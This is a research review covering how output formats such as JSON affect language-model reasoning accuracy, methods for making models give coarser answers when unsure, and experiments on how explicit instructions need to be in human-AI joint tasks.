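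Ken Adams, who writes about contract drafting, argues in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the test was too easy. One traditional extract contained the word "scienter". Adams found it in only 13 of the contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 for "negligence", so readers may have rejected an exaggerated version of legalese. Adams also sees no point in the question about enforceability, because two versions with the same meaning should be equally enforceable.

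Adams's most important objection is that the extracts left out phrases such as "time of the essence" and "indemnify and hold harmless". These phrases lead to disputes, and some lawyers believe they have legal effects that a paraphrase would lose. The experiment couldn't include them, because the two versions might then have meant different things. It shows that precision doesn't require convoluted sentences or rare words, but it doesn't show whether lawyers would give up terms of art.

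Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that lawyers likely keep writing in a convoluted style out of convenience and tradition, since they copy from existing templates. MIT News reports that the researchers later found that even non-lawyers adopt this style when asked to write laws, apparently because it conveys authority. This official tone can also make difficult wording seem precise.

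### How constrained decoding works

Software that uses a language model's answer often needs it in a fixed format. A common choice is JSON, which puts each piece of data in a labelled field, such as {"end_time": "11:47"}. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it through constrained decoding, which restricts the model's choice of each token.

At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. A separate program works out which tokens the format allows at that point, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, Z, so that they again add up to 1:

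new probability = old probability / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other token.

Suppose a model is about to fill in the end time of a meeting. It gives "late" (as in "late morning") a probability of 60%, "11" 25%, "12" 10% and "unknown" 5%. If the field accepts only clock times, the total probability of the allowed answers, Z, is 0.35, and the new probabilities are 71% for "11" and 29% for "12". The model now has to name an hour, even though its most likely answer was a coarser one.

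Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that this procedure can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same and the format allows the correct answer. Each step then divides that answer's probability by a number, Z, that is no greater than 1. If a model would give the right answer 40% of the time and the values of Z multiply to 0.8, enforcing the format raises that to 50%. Wrong answers in the right format can also become more likely.

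These conditions may not hold. A field that accepts only clock times rules out "late morning", and a format that applies from the first word of the response can change the model's reasoning, which the proof assumes stays the same.

### The early finding and the objections

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models reasoned worse under format restrictions, and that stricter restrictions generally lowered performance more. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% with specified fields, but about 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors, which probably explain much of the drop.

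One of the most striking losses came from the order of the output fields. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5-turbo's strict JSON mode always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model writes from left to right, so reasons that come after the answer can't improve it. A format that put the reason first would still be explicit.

Strict formats also helped with some tasks. When models had to choose from a fixed set of categories, JSON mode roughly matched or beat free text, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list. With a newer method that enforces the exact fields, GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.9 percentage points on the maths problems and gained 3.0 on the letter task.

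Kurt disputed the finding in *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output. Nguyen and colleagues describe the objection in this line of criticism as being that the comparisons between constrained and unconstrained answers were unfair. Kurt had a commercial interest, but later experiments support part of the objection.

### What newer models lose

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. The study tested ten models with JSON, XML, LaTeX and Markdown, the notation that chat assistants use for headings and lists. All six models with downloadable weights did worse on average in these formats than in free text. Their average losses ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points when the prompt only asked for the format and from 2.3 to 8.7 points when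 software enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request itself.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for the format. But when software forced GPT-5.4-nano to answer maths problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

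Lee and colleagues link the losses to shortened reasoning. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and correct answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. The losses thus occur partly because the model has less room to work through the problem, which a reader who sees only the final answer wouldn't notice.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a far larger loss for one of the models that Lee and colleagues had found unharmed. Fan's form had fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach and every step with a check, whereas Lee and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer. To separate the effect of the format from that of the extra work, Fan also asked for the same content in ordinary prose. The table shows accuracy on hard maths problems.

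| Model | Free text, short instruction | Prose with the same content as the form | JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku's score dropped largely because it reached the length limit before finishing. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with a limit four times as long, so the limit alone can't explain its drop. Fan's explanation is that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity, and that stronger models have some to spare. In support of this, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems hard enough to strain its capacity. The difference is only seven answers out of 133, so it is weak evidence that formatting still lowers the best models' accuracy.

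In Fan's tests, output format had little effect on easy problems, so a developer who tests a format only on easy questions could conclude that it is harmless. Fan also cites work by Yuan and colleagues that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Nguyen and colleagues judge enforcement more favourably than Lee and colleagues do. Across eleven open models, they found that enforcing a format matched or beat asking for it when the prompt stayed the same. Different marking methods probably explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer even from badly formatted text, so enforcement could do little to raise scores. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't extract it. That method suits a developer whose software needs valid JSON, but it is less relevant to a person who can read the answer anyway.

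Rules about the answer itself produced the largest gains in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, up to 17.4%. In the letter task, for example, the software required exactly four or eight letters, depending on the number of names. Such rules work when the form of the right answer is known beforehand, which is rare for open questions.

Small models are especially vulnerable to errors caused by strict output formats. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns about wrong answers in a valid format, which software will accept without raising an error. A model with fewer than 3 billion parameters may need to write out its arithmetic, which is awkward in a format designed for software.

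The most dependable remedy is to let the model answer freely, then put the answer into the required format. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1 billion parameters write a free draft before producing strict JSON. The share of school maths answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering first and reformatting later significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. This approach requires a second call to the model and roughly doubles the amount of text generated.

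When Lee and colleagues asked five models for open-ended writing in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting documents, quality scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points. Another language model gave the scores, so they aren't evidence of what people like. The scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the LaTeX commands before grading, so the presence of markup alone doesn't explain the drop. Writing first and reformatting later recovered only part of the lost quality, and letting the models reason privately beforehand did not reliably help.

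## Matching the level of detail to what the model knows

A form that accepts only clock times makes a model name an hour even when "late morning" is more likely to be correct. Models also give too much detail without a form. When asked for a date of birth, a model that reliably gets only the year right will usually add a day and a month, which makes the whole answer false. Giving a less specific answer, such as the year alone, prevents many of these errors and keeps more information than deleting the doubtful claim. This helps most when the model would otherwise be wrong, so accurate models benefit less. Researchers have mostly measured correctness and detail, and have hardly tested whether ordinary readers like less specific answers.

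### Specific answers about unknown people

The speaker in Grice's example, who says only "Somewhere in the South of France", has to notice what he doesn't know and then choose a less specific phrase. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models hold the internal information they would need to do the same. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often a name appears in it. They replaced the names of real people, companies and products with similar-sounding invented ones, and had the models complete sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in". The median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

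They then trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One probe used the activations at the end of the name to distinguish real names from invented ones. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, it scored above 90% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Another used the activations just before the completion to predict whether the next words would be specific, like "Victoria", or generic, like "a region in Australia". This second probe did no better than chance in the early layers but became reliable in the later ones.

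The models didn't combine the two signals. They mostly wrote specific completions for both real and invented names, although an invented person has no correct birthplace. Srinivas and colleagues also gave the models ready-made completions and compared their probabilities. The smallest models assigned higher probability to generic completions, but larger ones assigned higher probability to specific completions, even when these were wrong and the generic ones were right. Adding background about the person strengthened this tendency.

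The probe for names may detect only that a name is rare, not that the model lacks a particular fact about the person. Some of the generic completions were also poor alternatives. "Allan Peiper was born in his hometown" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so its low probability just reflects how people write. "Australia" would be a fairer test. The Pythia models also have had none of the training that turns a language model into an assistant. The experiment shows that fairly simple models have what they need to back off, but it doesn't show how often current assistants fail to use it.

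### Giving credit for coarse answers

Ordinary tests give a model no reason to give a less precise answer when it doesn't know the details. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor, was born. The answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The correct date is 1 December 1958, so all three answers got only the year right. A test that accepts only the full date would mark "1958" wrong too.

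Yona and colleagues therefore built a set of 12,452 questions, each with correct answers listed from most to least specific. For example, the answers to a question about where someone studied are "Rhodes University", "Makhanda, South Africa" and "South Africa". A reply is accurate if it matches any answer on the list. Its informativeness is e^(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the position of the matching answer and λ sets how quickly informativeness falls as the answers become less specific.

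They also proposed producing coarse answers by sampling several replies and having a model state the most specific thing consistent with all of them. Accepting coarse answers raised the measured accuracy of these combined replies by nearly 20 percentage points, but that of ordinary replies by only about 5, because ordinary replies are seldom coarse.

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" did less well, cutting errors from 42% to 31% but leaving 17% of questions unanswered. Combining replies left only 6% unanswered and raised the share of correct coarse answers from about 5% to 16%. Some of these coarse answers may be lucky guesses, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest "Russia" as a birthplace. Lucky guesses matter a lot when measuring what a model knows, but less to a reader who only needs the country.

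### Coarsening one claim at a time

A long answer can mix reliable claims with doubtful ones in the same sentence. In February 2023, a demonstration by Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system, though such pictures had existed for nearly two decades. Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, point out that a less specific claim, that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets, would have been true.

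Their method, selective abstraction, makes this kind of change automatically:

1. The model writes an answer as usual.
2. It splits the answer into single claims, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland".
3. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of coarser versions, each of which must follow from the one before, such as "born in Poland" and then "born in Europe". It rates these too and keeps the finest version above the threshold. If no version passes, it drops the claim.
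4. It writes up the remaining claims as continuous text.

Suppose the model's confidence is 60 for Warsaw, 88 for Poland and 97 for Europe. With a threshold of 85 the output will be "Poland", and with a threshold of 95 it will be "Europe". The method depends on the model writing sensible coarser versions, which it usually did. Goren and colleagues checked 582 coarsening steps by hand and found that in 96.2% of them the new version was less specific than the previous one and followed from it.

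Comparing a coarsened text with the original requires some measure of how much a claim tells the reader. Theirs depends on how many things of the same kind the claim fits. If there are N people in total and the claim is true of n of them, its information is

I = 1 − log n / log N.

A claim that fits everyone scores 0, and one that fits a single person scores 1. The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. In natural logarithms, this gives

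- "born in London": 1 − 9.92 / 16.33 = 0.39
- "born in England": 1 − 11.82 / 16.33 = 0.28

Replacing "London" with "England" therefore keeps about 70% of the claim's information, even though the claim now fits nearly seven times as many people, whereas deleting the claim keeps none. A text's total information is the sum of the information in its separate claims.

The measure does not account for the reader's purpose, so "born in England" scores 0.28 whether the reader wants to know a writer's nationality or find the writer's birth certificate.

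### Risk and coverage

Goren and colleagues measure the coverage and risk of each revised text. Coverage is the amount of information in the revised text divided by the amount in the original. Risk is the share of the revised text's claims that a fact-checking program can't support from Wikipedia. Raising the threshold lowers both. The table shows an example, a biography of the film director George Cukor written by the open model gpt-oss-20b.

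| Threshold | Risk | Coverage | His birth | His death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 100% | 4 August 1899, St. Paul, Minnesota | 11 August 1993, Beverly Hills, aged 94 |
| 75 | 38% | 68% | The 1890s, St. Paul, Minnesota | 11 August 1993, Beverly Hills, aged 94 |
| 98 | 17% | 18% | The 1890s | As "an older adult" |

Cukor was born in New York in July 1899 and died in 1983. The moderate threshold corrected the date of birth by making it less specific, but kept the wrong birthplace and date of death because the model was confident about both. The strict threshold removed those errors along with nearly everything a reader would want to know. It also damaged the prose, since the final version garbles a film title by mentioning a production that "paired Katharine Hepburn with the role of Woman of the Year".

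Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. A lower curve is better because it means fewer errors for the same amount of information kept. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, and smaller is better. The next table compares coarsening doubtful claims with deleting them, on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. The areas are multiplied by 100.

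| Model | Biographies, deleting | Biographies, coarsening | Other subjects, deleting | Other subjects, coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Coarsening performed better in all ten comparisons. It reduced the area by an average of 20.7% for biographies and 13.2% for the other subjects. The largest reduction was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2's biographies, but that percentage slightly overstates the benefit because GPT-5.2 made few errors to begin with. In absolute terms, the area for gpt-oss-120b shrank by almost four times as many points.

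Most of the advantage seems to come from handling claims separately. The results were nearly as good when the model freely rewrote each doubtful claim instead of working through a series of coarser versions. Selective abstraction reduced the area by a further 7% to 8% on average, and it did slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. Instructing the model to match its level of detail to its confidence while writing was much less effective, so developers who only add such a line to the prompt shouldn't expect the gains in the table. At the same coverage, the share of unsupported claims averaged 12 percentage points higher than with selective abstraction for biographies and 10 points higher for other subjects.

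Goren and colleagues also tried the method on requests for advice and speculation, where no fact-checker can measure risk. One user asked why a friend hadn't replied to messages after a small argument. The original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75, the method reduced this to "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." The original guesses were uncertain but useful because they were specific, and the user presumably knew they were guesses. Here, a hedge such as "might be" protects the reader better than a coarser claim.

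### Whether the coarser text is more useful

A text with fewer errors can still be less helpful. To test this, Goren and colleagues compared 100 coarsened answers, 20 from each of the five models, with the originals. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged each pair three times without being told which text was which. The researchers instructed it to take the position of the person who had asked, to weigh correctness and relevant information together, and not to favour a text for its length. It could look up two web sources per pair.

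The coarsened text won 58 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 21. It won more often than it lost at every threshold tested, including the strictest, 90. The results varied a lot between models, though. The coarsened text won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none with gpt-oss-120b, but won 3 and lost 12 with GPT-5.2.

Goren and colleagues suggest that the two versions of GPT-5.2's answers were often about equally correct, so the original won by being more detailed or better organised. This fits the small areas in the table above. If so, coarsening will be less useful for newer and more accurate models, except on questions that are hard for them too. Each model contributed only 20 pairs, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

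The test is also weak evidence about what people like. A human judged only 30 of the pairs and agreed with the language model's majority verdict on 25. The judge had instructions to consider correctness and information, and could look things up. Most people who read a biography of George Cukor don't check when he died, so they would see a vaguer text without knowing that it avoided errors.

### Setting the level of caution

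Models are often too sure of themselves, so a confidence threshold of 90 doesn't mean that 90% of the claims will be right. Developers can correct for this by trying different thresholds on questions whose answers they already know, finding one that keeps errors below a target, and applying it to new questions of the same kind. In Goren and colleagues' experiments, thresholds chosen this way produced an average risk close to the target.

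Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, apply the same idea to single answers, using repeated sampling instead of stated confidence. A model answers a question 100 times, and another model sorts the replies into distinct answers. The first set contains only the most common answer. The method then enlarges the set step by step, adding the answers closest in meaning first. If the most common date for Brexit is 2020, for example, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. This order makes each set easier to describe. For each set, a language model writes a claim that covers the answers inside it and excludes those outside.

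Larger sets give coarser claims that are more likely to be true. A statistical test on the calibration questions then picks how many of the 100 replies the set must cover, so that

P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where ε is the error rate the developer will accept and α is the chance that the guarantee fails. The guarantee applies to the average over many similar questions, not to any single answer.

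Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. On held-out questions, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range and rose as the claims became coarser. They tried error limits from 95% down to 55%, so even the strictest allowed more than half the answers to be wrong. A small Llama 3 model using the method was right more often than GPT-4o, which scores 38.2%. This comparison favors the smaller model because the grader accepted its coarse answers, while GPT-4o's score comes from the ordinary test.

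The method also worked on 4,289 questions people had typed into Google. When Jiang and colleagues simply told the model to make its claims less specific, it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", whatever confidence level they requested.

Their examples show that a less specific answer can still be wrong or useless. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the method broadened the wrong answer "Kyiv" to a cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, which was still wrong. They also trained a model to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. Given "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" and a request for moderate confidence, it changed the date to "in the year 1994". When asked for higher confidence, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". That answer is safe but useless, so a guarantee about errors does not ensure that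 an answer is useful.

Coarsening an answer can also be the wrong response when the model is unsure what the user means. One of the paper's examples is the largest city in the US, which is New York by population and Sitka, Alaska, by area. The model could ask which measure the user means instead of finding a phrase that covers both cities.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user set a target for the share of correct facts in the request, for example by asking for information that the model is 90% confident about. To make training data, they had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write biographies. GPT-4 split these into separate facts, and Mistral rated how likely each was to be true. The researchers removed the least likely facts one at a time until the share of correct facts reached the target, then trained Mistral on the shortened texts. The table shows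 how often new biographies met each target.

| | 80% of facts correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Target in the request, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Target in the request, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Stating the target did not help the untrained model. Training helped, most of all at the strictest target, but the trained model still missed each target more than three-quarters of the time. Any text that meets the 100% target also meets the 90% one, yet the trained model met the 100% target more often, probably because it wrote much less when asked for complete certainty.

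Gong and colleagues compare their method to how people weigh accuracy against informativeness, as Yaniv and Foster described it. But Yaniv and Foster's participants widened their estimates when they were unsure, while Gong and colleagues' method only deletes facts. Since coarsening beat deletion in all ten of Goren and colleagues' comparisons, training on coarsened texts would probably have kept more information at the same level of accuracy.

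### Training a model to choose the level itself

Sampling 100 replies or rewriting every claim takes time. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, trained four open models to answer at a suitable level of detail straight away. Most of the training questions were about when and where 1,640 well-known people were born and died, with a tenth of them held back for testing.

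Each model answered every question 20 times. A program then chose as the training target the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. For example, if all 20 answers gave 1879 as the year of Einstein's birth, but only 12 said March and 7 said the 14th, the target would be "1879". If no value reached 16, not even a century or a continent, the target was "I don't know". Ellinger and Groh rewrote the model's own answers to state the target, so that the model would learn a new level of detail without learning a new style.

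They added a small number of questions on other subjects, such as who founded a company, where answers are harder to compare automatically. For these, they started from a list of correct answers and kept the most specific one to which the model gave a higher probability than to 20 wrong alternatives. These questions made up 5% of the training by weight.

The training targets for the dates and places contain the details a model gives consistently, whether or not they are correct. Before training, Gemma 4 31B, the largest of the four models, dated the film director David Lean's death to 20 April 1991. After training it answered "April 1991", which is correct, since he died on the 16th. But before training it also put the chemist Harold Urey's birth in 1898 in all 20 samples, so the trained model answered "1898", although Urey was born in 1893.

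### Scoring detail against errors

To decide whether the trained answers were better, Ellinger and Groh needed a score that gives credit for detail and penalises mistakes. An answer earns −1 if it is wrong, 0 if the model gives no answer, and G if it is correct. For dates, G depends on the length w of the period that the answer names, in years:

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 / (1/365)).

A correct year earns log(1,000) / log(365,000) = 0.54. The numerator measures how far the answer narrows down a span of 1,000 years, and the denominator measures how far an exact day would. For places, the calculation uses the number of cities that fit the answer.

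| Correct date | G | Correct place | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Country | 0.51 |
| Year | 0.54 | Region | 0.80 |
| Month | 0.73 | City | 1 |
| Day | 1 | | |

The score implies a rule for when to give a less precise answer. Suppose a model is sure of the year and has a probability p of getting the exact day right. Giving the day scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and giving the year scores 0.54, so the exact day is worth the risk only if p is above 77%. If wrong answers scored 0 instead of −1, the threshold would be 54%. How much a less precise answer improves the score therefore depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers, and the right penalty varies with the use.

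The next table gives the average scores on the test questions, multiplied by 100. "Best fixed level" means cutting all of the untrained model's answers to the same level of detail, such as the year, using whichever level turned out to score highest.

| Model | Dates, before | Dates, after | Dates, best fixed level | Places, before | Places, after | Places, best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
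| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 | −34.1 | 9.5 | −7.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 | −12.0 | 4.8 | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 | −19.3 | 12.5 | −7.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 | 19.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |

The three smaller models improved on both kinds of question and scored at least as well as the best fixed level of detail. This suggests that they learned more than to answer every question more vaguely, though only three of their six advantages over the fixed level were clearly larger than chance would produce. In other tests, all four trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer when the untrained model had been less confident, which also supports this interpretation.

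Unanswered questions also contributed to the higher scores, along with coarser answers. Comparing the scores with and without the penalty shows how many answers were wrong. Before training, Ministral got 44% of the places right and 56% wrong. Afterwards it got 32% right and 6% wrong, and didn't answer the other 62%. This is much better for someone who would act on a wrong answer, but worse for someone who can easily check. Without the penalty, all four models scored lower on places after training.

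On questions about places, sampling 20 replies and combining them, as Yona and colleagues proposed, scored higher than training for Ministral and Qwen, at 16.6 and 18.0. Training did better on dates for all three smaller models, and it needs only one reply per question.

### Why Gemma did worse

Training helped Gemma with dates, but less than cutting every date to the year did, and it made no reliable difference for places. The problem was clearer on new kinds of question, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Before training, Gemma gave no answer to 51% of these questions, got 25% right and got 24% wrong. After training, it almost always gave an answer, and got 36% right and 61% wrong.

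Ellinger and Groh suggest that the rule of 16 matching answers may have encouraged this, and the training data support their explanation. Gemma's 20 answers usually agreed with each other, so only 105 of its 4,339 targets for dates and places were "I don't know", compared with 748 of 3,418 for LFM, the smallest model. Gemma was therefore trained almost entirely on examples that gave an answer, although it already abstained when it should have. Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy when a model repeats its mistakes, and a stricter rule would not have helped with Urey, where all 20 answers agreed.

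### A "preference" that nobody expressed

Ellinger and Groh report that for the three smaller models, LFM, Ministral and Qwen, the trained versions' answers were preferred to the originals'. On the new kinds of question, the trained versions won 46%, 32% and 39% of comparisons, and the originals won 4%, 6% and 12%. The rest were ties or pairs in which both answers were wrong. For Gemma, the trained version won 14% and the original 47%. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the trained Gemma lost, it gave a wrong answer where the original abstained.

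To produce these figures, a language model graded whether each answer was correct and which of the two was more detailed, and a fixed rule then chose the winner. Under that rule, a correct answer beats an abstention, an abstention beats a wrong answer, and the more detailed of two correct answers wins. People labelled a sample of answers for detail and correctness so that Ellinger and Groh could check the grading, but no one asked them which answer they preferred, so the figures don't measure people's preferences.

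The rule can favour answers that few people would want. Asked who wrote the *Henriade*, LFM originally answered "Jean Racine". After training, it answered that a French author wrote it. Voltaire wrote it, so the less specific answer is true and wins. But "an author" would also have beaten "Jean Racine". Ellinger and Groh compared such empty answers with those of every model, before and after training, and the empty answers always won more often than they lost. The closest result was for trained Qwen, which won 33% of the comparisons and lost 48%.

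The answer "a French author" is no use to someone looking for the book in a library, but "Racine" would send them to the wrong shelf. If people voted between the two answers, "Racine" could easily win, as the narrow but wrong estimate did in Yaniv and Foster's question about the United Nations.

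## Joint tasks: leaving things open, asking, or spelling them out

Whether "a French author" is a useful answer depends on what someone wants to do with it, which a grading rule can only approximate. In a joint task, one partner's message has to lead the other to the right object or action, so researchers can count how often it does. More specific messages usually work better. But many of these experiments vary the messages a model receives, not the ones it writes. They test how missing detail affects a model, which doesn't get bored or irritated, so they are only indirect evidence of whether people mind explicit answers.

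### Instructions with less and less detail

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses recordings of a puzzle game. A person, the Helper, sees a target pattern and describes a piece. A model, the Worker, sees 24 pieces, picks one and places it.

The researchers replaced the Helpers' instructions with versions at four levels of detail. The most specific gave the piece's number, colour, pattern and position. The next left out the number, the third was "Place the pink piece", and the last was "Place the next piece". The Helpers' own wording was a fifth level, in the middle.

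Three models then acted on each version. In a separate request, each model gave a probability p for every piece. Poelitz and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one piece has all the probability and 3.18 when all 24 have equal probability. The table shows the average change with each step towards less detail, when the models received the pieces as images.

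| Model | Correct, among pieces placed (points) | Turns on which it placed a piece (points) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −21.2 | −9.3 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5 | −20.2 | −24.3 | +0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.5 | −23.2 | +0.47 |

In the results the paper highlights, errors rose from 0% with the most specific instructions to 77% with the least specific, and entropy rose from 1.29 to 2.77. The rise in entropy is roughly the difference between choosing among four equally likely pieces and choosing among 16. The two newer models also placed far fewer pieces as the instructions became less specific.

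The last level, "Place the next piece", is underspecified. Poelitz and colleagues call it vague, but it has no borderline cases. The top level is artificial because a Helper can't see the pieces or their numbers. The Helpers' own wording is more informative about ordinary use. With that wording, GPT-4.1 chose the right piece about 53% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 67%, so people's usual descriptions left plenty of room for improvement. Templates produced the more detailed versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort a person would need to write them.

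How much detail an instruction needs depends on the alternatives. In another test, the researchers kept the instruction the same (for example, "place the spiral piece") but changed the other pieces. When they added five pieces similar to the target, the models made many more mistakes, but their entropy hardly rose. They often switched to a look-alike and were almost as confident in it as they had been in the right piece. So the models became less certain when an instruction sounded incomplete, but mostly not when a normal-sounding one fitted several pieces.

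In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested words that are vague in the strict sense. Claude Haiku 4.5 received requests such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. Tabach tried ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", but the model's typical responses took only five values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50%, "moderately" produced 45%, and "drastically" produced 70%.

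When the request also gave the current percentage, that figure usually mattered more than the word. Starting from 75%, all ten words typically led to 80%. Some of this is sensible, since there is little room for a drastic increase above 75%. Tabach also chose the order of the words without testing it on people, who might not distinguish "slightly" from "marginally" either. But when the request gave an exact target percentage, the model set it, so a user who has a number in mind gains nothing by using an adverb instead.

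### Why length is a poor measure of explicitness

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) examined whether longer messages work better, as one might expect if detail helps. It used a building game in which every player is a language model, so no person had to read the messages. Three Directors each see a different side of a block structure. On each turn they all write instructions, and a Builder chooses one to act on. The researchers scored each move from 0, for an illegal move, to 6, for one that fitted both the target structure and the Director's view of it.

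Message length had almost no relation to the score. The rank correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, was −0.008 over all messages with each of the two Builder models, and ranged from −0.09 to 0.13 for individual Directors. The shortest messages didn't do reliably worse than the others.

The researchers' own definition of a recoverable message helps to explain this. Let U be the set of facts a message conveys, including any unintended readings, D the facts the Director knows, and W the facts that the board already shows. A message is fully recoverable if

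|U ∩ D| / |U ∪ (D \ W)| = 1,

where the vertical bars count the facts in a set and D \ W means the facts in D that aren't in W. Suppose a Director knows four facts that the board doesn't yet show. A short message that conveys two of them scores 2/4. A long one that conveys all four, plus four wrong or unintended ones, scores 4/8. The second message contains four times as many facts, but the two scores are the same. Omission and padding both lower the ratio, which is a compact version of Grice's maxim of quantity, and a word count can't distinguish padding from useful detail.

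The puzzle instructions illustrate the same point. "Place piece #6" is one word shorter than "Place the next piece" but, unlike it, identifies a specific piece. Directors may also write more when a move is hard to explain, in which case the extra words could help and still show no correlation with success.

VanderHoeven and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more sensitive to what a message contains than to how long it is. Messages with the right colour, size and layer led to better moves. The correlation was statistically reliable but only 0.06 to 0.07, so accurate content didn't explain much either. One reason may be that the teams were bad at the game. In the main tests, with a tool that let the Builder check possible moves first, they added only 6% to 9% of the structure in 20 turns.

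The one exception involved a wordy Director and a weaker Builder. Before any training for the game, Qwen3.5-9B as Director wrote messages of 65 to 601 words to the older Builder, GPT-4.1-mini, while GPT-5.4-mini as Director wrote 13 to 41. GPT-4.1-mini tended to fail more often as Qwen's messages grew longer. The newer Builder, GPT-5.4-mini, handled the long messages better. A person reading 600 words before placing one block would presumably do worse than either Builder.

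### Saying exactly what was done

The best evidence here about what models write for people comes from another part of the puzzle study. Workers often confirmed a move by repeating the Helper's loose description, so a Helper who couldn't see the board couldn't notice a mistake. Poelitz and colleagues showed recorded turns to 210 people in the UK, who took the Helper's role and decided whether to accept each move. About 36% of the moves were correct. Each person saw one of five versions.

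| What people saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Original message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The precise description made the messages about five words longer and reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points, while acceptance of correct ones stayed the same. People could compare the description with the piece they had wanted. The messages sounded just as confident as before, so a more cautious tone doesn't explain the change.

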